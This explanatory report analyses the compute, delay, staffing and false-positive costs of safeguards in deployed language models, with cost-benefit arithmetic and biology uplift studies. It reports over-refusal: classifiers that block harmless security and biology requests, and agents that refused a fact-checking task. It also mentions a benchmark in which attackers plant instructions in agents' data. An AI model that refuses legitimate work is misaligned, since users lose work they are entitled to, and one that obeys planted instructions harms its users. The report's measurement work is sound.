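# Who bears the cost of safety overhead in deployed language models

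## What safety overhead is and where it arises

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. A company that offers one to the public usually adds safeguards, which are measures to prevent or detect harmful use or behaviour, such as standing instructions to the model, automatic screening of requests and answers, and staff who investigate suspicious use. Safeguards use computing power, add delay, take up working hours, and occasionally block or weaken the answer to a harmless request. Safety overhead refers to these burdens in a service that is already running.

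Safety overhead affects people unevenly. Most users notice nothing, while a few can no longer use the product for their work. The people whom safeguards protect have often never used the service or paid for it.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a web-hosting firm runs a support assistant on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A customer finds her site defaced, pastes server logs into the chat, and asks how the attacker got in. Her request is harmless, but it resembles one an attacker might make.

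The service counts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the length of a Claude token as about 3.5 English characters. Input tokens are everything the model reads, and output tokens are everything it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the assistant reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500, the hosting firm pays 1.6 cents for the reading and 2 cents for the writing.

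The customer didn't write many of those 2,000 tokens. The firm puts a system prompt in front of every request, with instructions on what the assistant is for and what it must not do. If 500 tokens of it are safety rules, they cost 0.4 cents each time, about 11% of the bill for this request. Providers also add text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, giving Claude Opus 5.5 access to a tool adds a system prompt of 286 tokens, which the customer pays for as input. That text has nothing to do with safety, but it shows that customers can be billed for text they didn't write.

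Added text can cost far more than its length suggests if it pushes a prompt past a pricing threshold. Anthropic charges five times as much per token on Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest model, once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. A 500-token safety passage that lifts a prompt from 99,800 tokens to 100,300 raises the input charge from about one cent to about five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have a similar threshold at 272,000 input tokens, above which input costs twice as much and output 50% more, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

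An input check screens the request before the model writes anything. The check is usually a classifier, a model that scores text as allowed or not allowed, and the operator chooses the score at which the service intervenes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers run on every user request to its Fable models and on whatever else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The site owner's logs may well contain the attacker's code, in which case the check could flag her request because of text she did not write. A harmless request that a safeguard flags is called a false positive, and it would leave her with a refusal or a weaker answer.

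The input check also uses computing power on every request, harmless or not, and adds delay. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force, separates two kinds of delay. Input filters lengthen the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. Output filters lengthen the time until the answer is complete. Microsoft's *Performance and latency* (2024), guidance for customers of its Azure OpenAI service, acknowledges the delay and suggests that customers might explore doing without the filters for some lower-risk uses.

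Next, in a stage called prefill, the model processes the input tokens in parallel and keeps the intermediate results it will need to write its response. Prefill time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input, so the safety rules in the system prompt also add delay. Prompt caching removes most of that delay because the provider stores the processed form of a repeated opening and reuses it.

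Then the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token requires reading all of the model's weights, which partly explains why output costs more than input. Two safeguards can act at this stage. One is the model's training, which may lead it to decline in ordinary prose. The other is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a probe runs on every exchange during generation and passes some exchanges to a larger classifier. The probe adds little computation because it uses numbers the main model has already computed.

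An output check scans the model's answer on its way to the reader. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's cloud service. In the default mode, the system holds back each part of the answer until the scan finishes. The asynchronous mode avoids this delay, but some text may reach the reader before the scan is done.

A block at this late point wastes the most because the model has already done much of the work. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges for the input and any output already sent. If the classifier cuts off the site owner's answer after 200 tokens, the hosting firm owes 2.4 cents and she has an incomplete answer that Anthropic advises discarding. The firm can arrange for a different, usually less capable model to answer the flagged request. This fallback gets her an answer but adds a second charge.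 If the refusal comes before any output, she also has to wait through the failed attempt before she sees anything.

Handling refusals takes engineering time that doesn't appear on any price list. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, not an error, so monitoring that tracks only error rates will miss it. The deploying firm's engineers must write code that detects the refusal, removes or rewords the message that triggered it, and decides whether to retry.

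Safety overhead also arises after the model answers. By default, use of the Fable models requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. This adds storage costs and is a problem for businesses that have promised their own clients to keep no data. Anthropic plans an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that runs the monitoring on data in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without retention.

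The last source of overhead is review, which is mostly human work. Anthropic invites users to report wrong blocks and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. It also takes applications from security teams and life scientists who want adjusted safeguards, which take time for applicants to prepare and for staff to assess.

A speed test of the model alone captures little of this overhead. Gaikwad distinguishes measurements of the "model engine", which exclude safety filtering, from measurements at the "application gateway", which include it along with other tasks such as checking a user's identity, so safety overhead is only part of the difference between the two.

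### The alignment tax

The idea that making AI safe takes extra work is older than these services. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an advanced AI with the right goals would need extra code and testing, and that its builders could not always take the fastest route. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He estimated that development would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than a rival project that took every shortcut.

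The phrase "alignment tax" came a little later. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He used it to mean the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply as competent as possible. Machine-learning researchers then used the term more narrowly, for the ability a model loses when its developers train it to behave well. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a discussion forum, explains that nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system if there is no tax, while at the maximum tax a safe system is useless and the choice is between an unsafe one and none at all.

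In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds. A development tax is the effort of making the model safe. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike guessed that this was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before launch. A performance tax is whatever the safe model does worse, including refusing legitimate requests.

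Leike also proposed expressing the performance tax in money, by measuring how much more computing the safe model needs on each run to match the unsafe one. If it must always make two attempts and keep the better, the tax is 100%. His next example is a model that needs the best of four attempts on 10% of tasks, for which he gives a tax of 40%. By his own definition it should be 30%, since the unsafe model would have made one of those four attempts anyway. The 40% figure is right only if the service makes a first attempt on those tasks, discards it and then makes four more. A fallback after a refusal also discards the first attempt, so its cost has to include that attempt.

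The term "alignment tax", or "safety tax", is best used for the whole extra cost of a safe system compared with an unsafe alternative, including research and training. Safety overhead is the part of this cost that arises in deployment. It recurs as long as the service runs, and most of it grows with traffic.

*AI safety tax dynamics*, posted on LessWrong in October 2024, treats the tax as a function of how capable the technology has become. The tax is the ratio S/C, where C is the total investment in capability and S is the total investment in safety that keeps the risk acceptable at that level of capability, both in dollars. Some problems have solutions that cost little to keep applying once found, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. S then levels off and the tax shrinks. If $10 million solves the problem, the tax is 10% when C is $100 million and 1% when C is $1 billion. In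 computer security, new technology keeps opening new lines of attack, so S rises with C and the tax persists. Many technologies probably mix the two patterns, with the tax peaking while the hard problem is unsolved and then continuing at a lower level. The tax is also higher when people accept less risk, since a stricter limit requires a larger S at every C.

These quantities are cumulative totals that mix research with day-to-day costs, so they do not translate directly into cents per request, but overhead in deployed services also depends on capability. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and type of risk, based on what the model can do. When its classifiers flag a request to Fable as offensive hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer it instead. The site owner's question could therefore trigger a safeguard on the stronger model but not on the weaker one. Overhead can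 also fall without a change in capability. In August 2026, Anthropic revised the biology classifier on its Fable models, and it says this substantially reduced false positives.

### Who can end up paying

The provider initially pays for most safeguards, since it runs the classifiers and employs the reviewers. Who ultimately bears the cost depends on the provider's choices and its market. If it raises prices, the cost moves to business customers such as the hosting firm, which can absorb the increase or pass it on to end users. If it holds prices and accepts a smaller profit, its investors bear the cost. If it saves money by weakening the safeguard, it exposes third parties, who had no say in the decision, to a greater risk of harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

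Safety overhead also falls on legitimate specialists whose work resembles misuse, but their loss is easy to overlook because it appears on no invoice. Anthropic says that its classifiers catch a large fraction of biology requests that could serve good or bad ends, including work on viruses and drug design, and it does not currently recommend the Fable models for professional biology research. A virologist on an ordinary subscription pays the same price as a novelist but gets a weaker model for the questions that matter most to her.

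Economists use the word incidence for who ultimately bears a cost, which can differ widely from who is first charged. Incidence is hard to infer from published prices. Anthropic lists separate charges for web searches, running code and keeping processing inside the United States, but none for safety classifiers, so their cost must come out of the general price or out of profit. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1, and both run classifiers on every request, but a buyer cannot tell from the lower price whether the overhead fell, something else became cheaper, or Anthropic accepted a thinner margin. Cross-subsidies, in which some buyers pay for others, are even harder to detect from a price list.

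### An invented service for the arithmetic

Providers publish few of the figures needed for a full account, so this section uses an example with invented numbers. A service answers one billion requests a year, about 2.7 million a day, and its provider spends an average of $0.05 to serve each one before adding any safeguards.

Serving then costs $50 million a year. Each percentage point of extra computing adds $500,000, and each tenth of a percentage point of wrongly flagged traffic means a million harmless requests refused or answered by a weaker model. At this scale, the 23.7% of extra computing that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured for an early screening system would cost $11.85 million a year, though later designs need far less. Unlike the extra computing, the million requests don't come with a dollar figure, and the harm depends heavily on who sent them. A student who rewords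 a question loses a minute, while the owner of the defaced site may lose a day's trade.

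## Measuring the compute and delay a safeguard adds

The 23.7% in the last example comes from comparing two measurements, one with a screening system and one without. The figure is of little use unless the reader knows which conditions the two measurements shared. If the service with screening gave shorter answers, ran on a busier machine or used a model that needed less compute, the percentage would change even though the screening system stayed the same.

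### A matched comparison

The baseline should be the same service on the same hardware, with only the safeguard switched off. The tester sends identical requests to both versions and makes sure that both produce identical answers. A tester can easily break that last condition by accident. If the guard stops an answer after 50 tokens and the unguarded answer runs to 1,000, the guarded request takes less compute and time, so a careless comparison would suggest that the guard reduces both. It is better to let the guard score everything without blocking any answers during the timing test, and to measure the effects of blocking separately.

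Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed this design closely in testing *ADTGuard*, a probe that scores every token before release. They attached it to Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They timed 380 pairs of requests, running both requests in each pair on the same GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models. The model always output the most likely next token and could not end its answer early, so both requests produced the same text.

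With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, the guard increased the average request time from 19.32 seconds to 21.71. The added 2.39 seconds is a 12.36% increase, or 2.33 milliseconds per output token. The delay per token stayed between 2.31 and 2.35 milliseconds as the prompt grew from 128 tokens to 2,048, so on this model and hardware one can estimate the delay for other answers by multiplying it by their length. The measurements exclude network time, so a customer would wait longer in total, and the percentage increase from the guard would be somewhat smaller.

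A guard's parameter count is a poor substitute for measuring the delay it adds. ADTGuard has 15.6 million parameters, about 0.2% as many as the model it monitors, but it adds 12% to the running time. The test processed one request at a time, without some standard speed-ups, and the model and the guard ran in turn. Much of the added time may have been spent moving data and waiting rather than on arithmetic.

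A full measurement records four things:

- computing, in GPU-seconds, counting every chip the safeguard occupies;
- money, which is GPU-seconds multiplied by what a GPU-second costs;
- the median delay, both to the first token and to the complete answer;
- the delay in slow cases, such as the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 requests in 100 finish.

Published tests often omit the slow cases. Wei and colleagues report averages with narrow margins of error, but these margins show only how precisely the average is known, not how long the slowest requests take. Their main setting has 100 pairs, so only about one request would fall beyond the 99th percentile. A service needs thousands of requests to measure delays in that range properly.

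The last step is to report each result per request and as a share of the total, because either one alone can mislead.

### Why percentages mislead

Suppose a check costs $0.0005. It adds 1% to the cost of a $0.05 request on the invented service, and 25% to the cost of a $0.002 request on a small model. A provider with an expensive model can therefore report a low overhead for a wasteful guard, and a provider's overhead percentage rises when it makes its main model cheaper. If the model behind the 23.7% figure cost half as much to run and its classifiers did not change, the overhead would be 47.4%.

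Delay follows the same pattern. In the ADTGuard test, the guard raised the wait for the first token from 24.7 milliseconds to 46.3 for a 128-token prompt, an increase of 87%, and from 202.8 to 228.3 for a 2,048-token prompt, an increase of 13%. It added 21.6 milliseconds to the short prompt and 25.5 to the long one, and few people would notice either.

### Computing without equal delay

An operator can run an input check before the main model starts or alongside it. Suppose the check takes 110 milliseconds and the model needs 100 to produce its first token. The user waits 210 milliseconds for that token if the check runs first, but 110 if both run at the same time on separate chips, which is 10 more than with no check. When both start together, a check that takes time G adds G − T to the wait if G is longer than the model's first-token time T, and adds nothing otherwise.

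The check uses the same amount of computing whether it runs before the model or alongside it. Running it alongside wastes a little more computing overall, because the model starts work on requests that the check then rejects. If the two share a chip, each slows the other, so the tester has to time them together.

Streaming also makes delay less noticeable. With ADTGuard, the gap between tokens grows from 18.8 milliseconds to 21.1, so text arrives at about 47 tokens a second instead of 53. Both are much faster than people read. Someone reading the answer as it appears is barely delayed, but a program that needs the complete answer waits the full extra 2.39 seconds. The provider supplies the extra computing in both cases. If each request occupies a chip for 12.36% longer, the chip serves 11% fewer requests an hour.

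### Separate guard models and written reasoning

Many services use a stand-alone guard, a second language model that reads a request or an answer and returns a verdict. The simplest guards write only the verdict. Reasoning guards write an explanation first, which tends to make them more accurate but much slower.

In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) timed both kinds of guard alongside their own, CoLaGuard, which reasons without writing out its steps. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) timed ARBITER, which generates short arguments for a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt before choosing between them. Both teams used a single Nvidia H100 GPU. The table also includes StepGuard, a guard for AI agents that Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built to write a short analysis of each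 action.

| Guard | What it writes | Tokens written | Time per check | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Verdict | 3.7 | 111 ms | Sai and colleagues |
| CoLaGuard 8B | Verdict, after unwritten reasoning | 12.9 | 342 ms | Sai and colleagues |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Full explanation and verdict | 289.4 | 4,408 ms | Sai and colleagues |
| Non-reasoning baseline for ARBITER | Verdict | not given | 67 ms | Islam and colleagues |
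| ARBITER 8B | Short arguments and verdict | not given | 664 ms | Islam and colleagues |
| StepGuard 4B | Short analysis and verdict | 195.5 | 600 ms | Zheng and colleagues |

Times from different teams are not strictly comparable, but within one team's results, the amount of text a safeguard generates affects the delay far more than the size of the model. The three-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner takes 3,801 milliseconds, only 14% less than the eight-billion-parameter version. CoLaGuard cuts the time by 92% at the same size.

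CoLaGuard first learns from written explanations, which training then replaces, one step at a time, with internal states. In use, it feeds its internal state back into itself six times before writing the verdict. Sai and colleagues compared the guards by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner both scored 83.8, and Llama Guard 3 scored 75.6. However, the saving leaves a reviewer handling a complaint with no explanation to read. The researchers also warn that biases from the training data may be harder to spot.

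In *Safety Through Reasoning*, a study at Nvidia, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) measured that reasoning adds 170.7% to a guard's delay, or 34.9% if the guard writes a single sentence. Islam and colleagues repeat both figures. The percentages are relative to a guard without reasoning that took 0.019 seconds, not to the whole request, so they amount to about 32 and 7 extra milliseconds.

Even those figures probably don't measure how long a user waits. The full explanations averaged about 300 tokens, and GuardReasoner took more than four seconds to write roughly that many. The Nvidia team ran its test on eight GPUs that processed many prompts together, so 0.019 seconds is almost certainly the length of the run divided by the number of prompts. The percentages are therefore a reasonable guide to compute but a poor guide to delay.

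The same study supports keeping explanations short for general safety checks. On general safety tests, guards trained on one-sentence and full-length explanations had the same average F1, 84.1. On tests with custom rules, such as a ban on tax advice, the full-length version scored 87.8 and the one-sentence version 85.4. An operator with unusual rules may therefore have to spend more per check than one with standard rules.

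Writing several tokens at once also saves time. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a guard that works this way and compared it with a conventional model of the same size that they had trained on the same data. The *BabelSafe* guard took about a third less time per token. Because both models derive from the same parent model, this comparison isolates the effect of writing several tokens at once better than a comparison between unrelated guards would.

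### StepGuard worked through

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as an email account. Its guard usually cannot run a check in parallel with other work, because it has to approve an action before the agent takes it. Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as banking and travel booking in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads.

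StepGuard took 599.9 milliseconds per check and made 4.22 checks per task, adding 2.53 seconds per task. The researchers report this as 7.24% of total task time, which implies a total of about 34.9 seconds, with 32.4 spent on everything except the guard. The guard adds 7.8% to those 32.4 seconds. In general, a safeguard that takes up a share s of the total time increases the time by s/(1 − s), so one that takes up half the total has doubled the time.

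The 32.4 seconds are not quite a true baseline, because a guard also changes what the agent does. When StepGuard blocks an action, the agent receives a message and tries something else, and this extra work counts as the agent's time. Results for another guard, ShieldAgent-THU, suggest how large this effect can be. Its 5.86 checks per task took 5.25 seconds, or 12.04% of the total time. The same calculation leaves 38.4 seconds for everything else, six more than with StepGuard. ShieldAgent-THU recognised only 42.3% of safe examples in a separate test, so it probably blocked many harmless steps that the agent then had to replace. If so, the guard's own running time was only about half of the delay it caused.

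If a GPU costs $3 an hour and handles one check at a time, guarding a task with StepGuard costs 0.21 cents. If the invented service's billion requests were all tasks like these, the guard would add $2.1 million to a serving bill of $50 million, or 4.2%. This is lower than the 7.8% it adds in time because, in this example, a second of the main model costs more than a second of the guard. Running several checks at once on each GPU would lower the guard's cost.

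### Costs that a timing test leaves out

A timing test keeps its chips busy, but a real service needs enough guard capacity for its busiest hour, so some of that capacity sits idle at night. The service also pays for staff and for processing requests that users resend after the guard wrongly blocks them. The next table adds these costs to the StepGuard example, again with invented figures.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year | Share of serving bill |
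|---|---|---|---|
| Guard computing, as timed | 2.53 seconds per task at $3 per GPU-hour | $2.1 million | 4.2% |
| Idle capacity | Guard chips busy 40% of the time | $3.2 million | 6.3% |
| Engineering | Four engineers at $300,000 each | $1.2 million | 2.4% |
| Human review | One request in 10,000, five minutes each, at $60 an hour | $0.5 million | 1.0% |
| Retries | 0.1% of requests wrongly flagged, two retries each | $0.1 million | 0.2% |

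The total is about $7.1 million, or 14% of the serving bill, and the timing test would have detected less than a third of it. Real proportions will differ. Engineering does not grow much with traffic, so a service a tenth of the size would spend the equivalent of 24% of its serving bill on the same four engineers. Idle capacity is an overhead only if the chips have no other use, so an operator that fills quiet hours with other work should charge less of it to safety.

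Measurements can overstate the overhead of logging. Most services already keep some records for billing and repairs, so only an extra copy or a longer retention period should be counted as part of the safeguard. The text takes little space. At 2,500 tokens per request, a billion requests a year produce about nine terabytes, and a second copy kept for 30 days would occupy less than one terabyte at a time. Controlling who can read the copy may well cost more than storing it.

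### What a delay costs users

The best-known evidence on how small delays affect users is old and comes from web search. In 2009 the Google engineer Jake Brutlag reported experiments in which the company slowed search results by 100 to 400 milliseconds for some users. Those users made 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches a day, and the drop grew the longer their results stayed slow.

If the hypothetical service lost requests at the same rate, it would lose two to six million a year. At a profit of one cent per request, it would lose $20,000 to $60,000 in profit, far less than the $500,000 cost of one percentage point of extra computing. This estimate counts only the provider's profit, not the value of the answers to the people who gave up.

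Users' reactions to delay in search only partly predict their reactions in chatbots. A person who expects an instant list of links may mind a delay that someone waiting 20 seconds for a long answer would not notice. But small delays can matter more with an agent that makes dozens of checks, because they add up. An operator can measure the effect of delay by copying Google's method of slowing the service slightly for a random group of users for several weeks and measuring how much less they use it. The test should vary the wait for the first token separately from the speed of the text that follows, since safeguards affect the two differently.

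### Signs of bad accounting

Measurements of overhead can mislead when the test traffic differs greatly from real traffic. In the data that Wei and colleagues used to test detection, 17% of the responses in one collection and 57% in another were unsafe, while a public service would normally see a far smaller share. The share of unsafe content greatly affects the measured overhead if the guard writes more about suspicious requests or if the measurement includes blocking, but it has little effect if the guard does the same work on everything. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in their timing test by using only harmless prompts.

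An average delay reported without the slowest cases is also suspect. Suppose 99 checks in 100 take 100 milliseconds and the other takes five seconds. The average is only 149 milliseconds, but an agent that needs four checks has about a 4% chance of hitting at least one slow one, and an agent that needs 50 has about a 40% chance.

Claims of speed need a stated baseline. CoLaGuard is 12.9 times as fast as GuardReasoner but takes three times as long as Llama Guard 3. Speedups also depend on how many requests are processed together. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, a successor to ARBITER. When LR-Guard gives only a verdict, it is 133 times as fast as ARBITER on single prompts but 23 times as fast on batches of 50. A busy service should expect something closer to the lower figure.

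Measurements of a safeguard's overhead should be reported with its detection rate on the kind of harm the operator worries about. Llama Guard 3 8B is the fastest guard that Sai and colleagues timed, but in tests by Zhao and colleagues it caught only 3% of harmful requests phrased as professional or bureaucratic inquiries. Those requests broke rules drawn from regional AI regulations, which Llama Guard was not built to enforce, so the result does not show that it fails on other kinds of harm. But for an operator that has to enforce such rules, it would add 111 milliseconds of delay and provide very little protection.

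## Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost when the harm is rare

An operator who has measured a safeguard's overhead and detection rate still has to decide whether to run it. The comparison is easiest in dollars per request. A safeguard is worth its cost if

p × e × L > c + f × v + d

The left side is the harm the safeguard prevents on an average request, and the right side is what it costs.

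| Term | Meaning | How an operator might estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a request leads to serious harm if no safeguard acts | Trials of how much a model helps people, and expert forecasts |
| e | Share of that harm the safeguard prevents | Tests with the safeguard on and off, less an allowance for attackers who go elsewhere |
| L | Loss if the harm happens | Deaths, illness and damage, converted to dollars |
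| c | Running cost of the safeguard | A matched comparison, plus staff and idle capacity |
| f | Share of requests wrongly flagged | The flag rate, corrected by human review of a sample |
| v | Average loss from one false positive | Surveys, retries and abandoned tasks |
| d | Cost of the delay | Added seconds multiplied by the value of a user's time |

The chance p should include only the risk that the model adds, so it excludes damage that a person could have done with a search engine.

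The loss v is an average over very unequal cases. Suppose 99 refused users in 100 lose a minute, worth 50 cents at $30 an hour, and the other loses five hours, worth $150. The average is about $2. If one in ten loses five hours, the average is more than $15. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes a loss of the larger kind. Turner had AI agents fact-check a review of biosecurity research, got refusals from nearly every model he tried, and ended up checking the manuscript by hand.

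The delay a safeguard adds can cost more than the computing it uses. At $30 an hour, 100 milliseconds of a user's time is worth 0.08 cents, while 1% more computing on a five-cent request costs 0.05 cents. Few people could do anything useful with a tenth of a second, so the loss is probably smaller. There is no added delay if the check runs alongside the model and finishes first.

Testers can measure part of e by running one model with different safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With full safeguards, OpenAI's model refused every request in a test about evading biosecurity screening. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused, so the classifiers accounted for almost all the refusals. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the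 classifiers, so they no longer added anything on that test. The e of one safeguard therefore depends on which others are running. An operator who credits each safeguard with everything it would catch alone counts the same prevented harm more than once.

A refusal in a test is also weaker evidence than a prevented attack. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) compares rules for allowing, warning, redacting and refusing in biology, but it treats its results as benchmark proxies and makes no claim about actual biological risk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. An estimate of e based on fixed test prompts is probably too high.

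### The rule applied to the invented service

The hypothetical service answers a billion requests a year at a base cost of $0.05 each. The calculation below sets v to $2 and d to zero, and compares two levels of screening. The light level roughly matches published results for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and the heavy level roughly matches those for the earlier *Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | Light screening | Heavy screening |
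|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 1%, or $0.5 million | 23.7%, or $11.85 million |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.05%, or 500,000 | 0.38%, or 3.8 million |
| Loss to refused users | $1 million | $7.6 million |
| Total per year | $1.5 million | $19.45 million |
| Total per request | 0.15 cents | 1.95 cents |

Refusals make up two-thirds of the cost of light screening and computing makes up the rest, so an operator who looked only at the computing bill would underestimate the total.

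Suppose the service without screening has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and screening removes this chance entirely. Per request, p is then one in ten trillion, so small that annual figures are easier to use. Light screening costs $1.5 million a year, so it breaks even if the catastrophe would cost 10,000 times that, or $15 billion. Heavy screening breaks even at about $195 billion.

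These thresholds are inversely proportional to p and e. If the yearly chance is ten times smaller, the loss has to be ten times larger to justify the same spending. The same is true if the safeguard prevents only a tenth of the harm. Because the rule multiplies p by e, one column can represent both.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe that screening removes | Break-even loss, light screening | Break-even loss, heavy screening |
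|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $15 billion | $195 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $150 billion | $1.95 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.5 trillion | $19.5 trillion |

The table compares each design with no screening, but an operator who could use either design needs to compare them with each other. Heavy screening can easily be worth its cost compared with no screening but not compared with light screening. Suppose light screening prevents 90% of the harm and heavy screening prevents 95%. Upgrading from light to heavy costs $17.95 million a year and removes a further 5% of a one-in-10,000 risk, so it pays only if the catastrophe would cost more than about $3.6 trillion.

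### Why most flags are false

When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate safeguard mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of the billion requests are dangerous and light screening catches 950 of them, or 95%. It also flags 500,000 harmless requests, so about one flag in 530 is correct. With heavy screening at the same detection rate, one flag in 4,000 is correct.

Lowering the false positive rate would help far more than raising the detection rate, because catching every dangerous request would add only 50 correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the safeguard could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million. Light screening wrongly flags 500 times as many.

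A safeguard can still be worth running when more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Light screening costs $1.5 million and stops 950 dangerous requests, or about $1,600 for each. If one dangerous request in ten million leads to a catastrophe, which matches the yearly chance of one in 10,000, stopping one is worth $1,600 when the catastrophe would cost $16 billion. (This is slightly above the earlier $15 billion because screening now misses 5%.)

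The response to a flag should take into account how few flags are correct. When one flag in 530 is correct, it is reasonable to decline to answer or pass the request to a closer check, but closing the account or calling the police would punish hundreds of innocent people for each guilty one.

### Estimating a chance that has no track record

An operator can estimate the rate of a common harm such as fraud by dividing incidents by traffic, but this doesn't work for catastrophes. Public chatbots have been running for about four years, and even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 50%, there would be a one in 16 chance of going four years without one. It would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below one in 10,000. Billions of harmless answers don't reduce that number, because they all come from the same four years.

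The record also comes from weaker models than those now on sale, and most of them had safeguards running. A clean record might mean that few people want to cause mass harm, that the models couldn't help them, or that the safeguards worked, and each explanation implies a different value of p.

An operator can break the yearly chance of harm into two parts that are easier to study. The chance is roughly the number of serious attempts that use the service each year, multiplied by how much the model increases each attempt's chance of success. Researchers can measure this increase, called uplift, in experiments with volunteers, but no experiment can show how many people will try.

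### What the uplift studies found

The best evidence from a physical laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them either internet access alone or internet access plus the leading models of mid-2025. For eight weeks, participants worked alone, with goals but no protocols, on tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers.

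Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without it, and they tended to get further through the other tasks even when they didn't finish. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

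This lowers estimates of p for 2025 models, but by less than the headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work. In some ways, though, the trial was easier than a real attack, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

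The trial showed a large gap between test scores and laboratory results. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. An operator who estimated p from such scores would have expected far more uplift than the trial measured.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' chat logs and notebooks and finds that the models had often given wrong advice. This offers a different explanation from that of some readers, who took the result as proof that the barrier was hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, but many of those 56 had asked for several items and then used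 the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt with the right materials and method, and 12 of them succeeded. That 41% success rate at the hands-on step is much better than it first looked. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

That reanalysis suggests uplift has grown since the trial, but does not measure by how much. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Anthropic similarly judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

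A larger study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested planning instead of laboratory work. In it, 527 non-experts drew up chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack plans with either a search engine or an unreleased model. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which tool had been used. The researchers found what they defined as material uplift only in the radiological domain. After they added training data and updated the moderation system, the model no longer crossed their thresholds on retesting.

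The study's definition of "material" makes the result for biology less reassuring. A score had to rise by at least a tenth of its scale, which for the likelihood of mass casualties means ten percentage points. Experts rated that likelihood at only about 2.6% for the biological plans that participants made with the model. A model could therefore double the likelihood from 1.3% to 2.6% and still fall far short of the threshold. Other scores, such as technical accuracy, could have revealed uplift but did not. However, nobody carried out the plans, so all the scores are expert guesses about what would have happened.

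### From uplift to a yearly risk

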